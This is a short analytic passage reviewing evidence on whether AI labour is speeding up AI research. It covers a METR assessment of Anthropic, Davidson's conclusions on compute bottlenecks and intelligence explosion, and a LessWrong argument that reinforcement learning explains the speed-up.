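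Evidence from inside the companies is beginning to appear, but much of it is secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) concludes from the assessment that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but Davidson thinks a shortage could arise later and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

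The acceleration may also have a simpler cause, the step to large-scale reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's change coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, and AI agents were not good enough at the time to explain it. Anthropic's later change could be the same step, which would not show that software can keep improving itself on fixed hardware.
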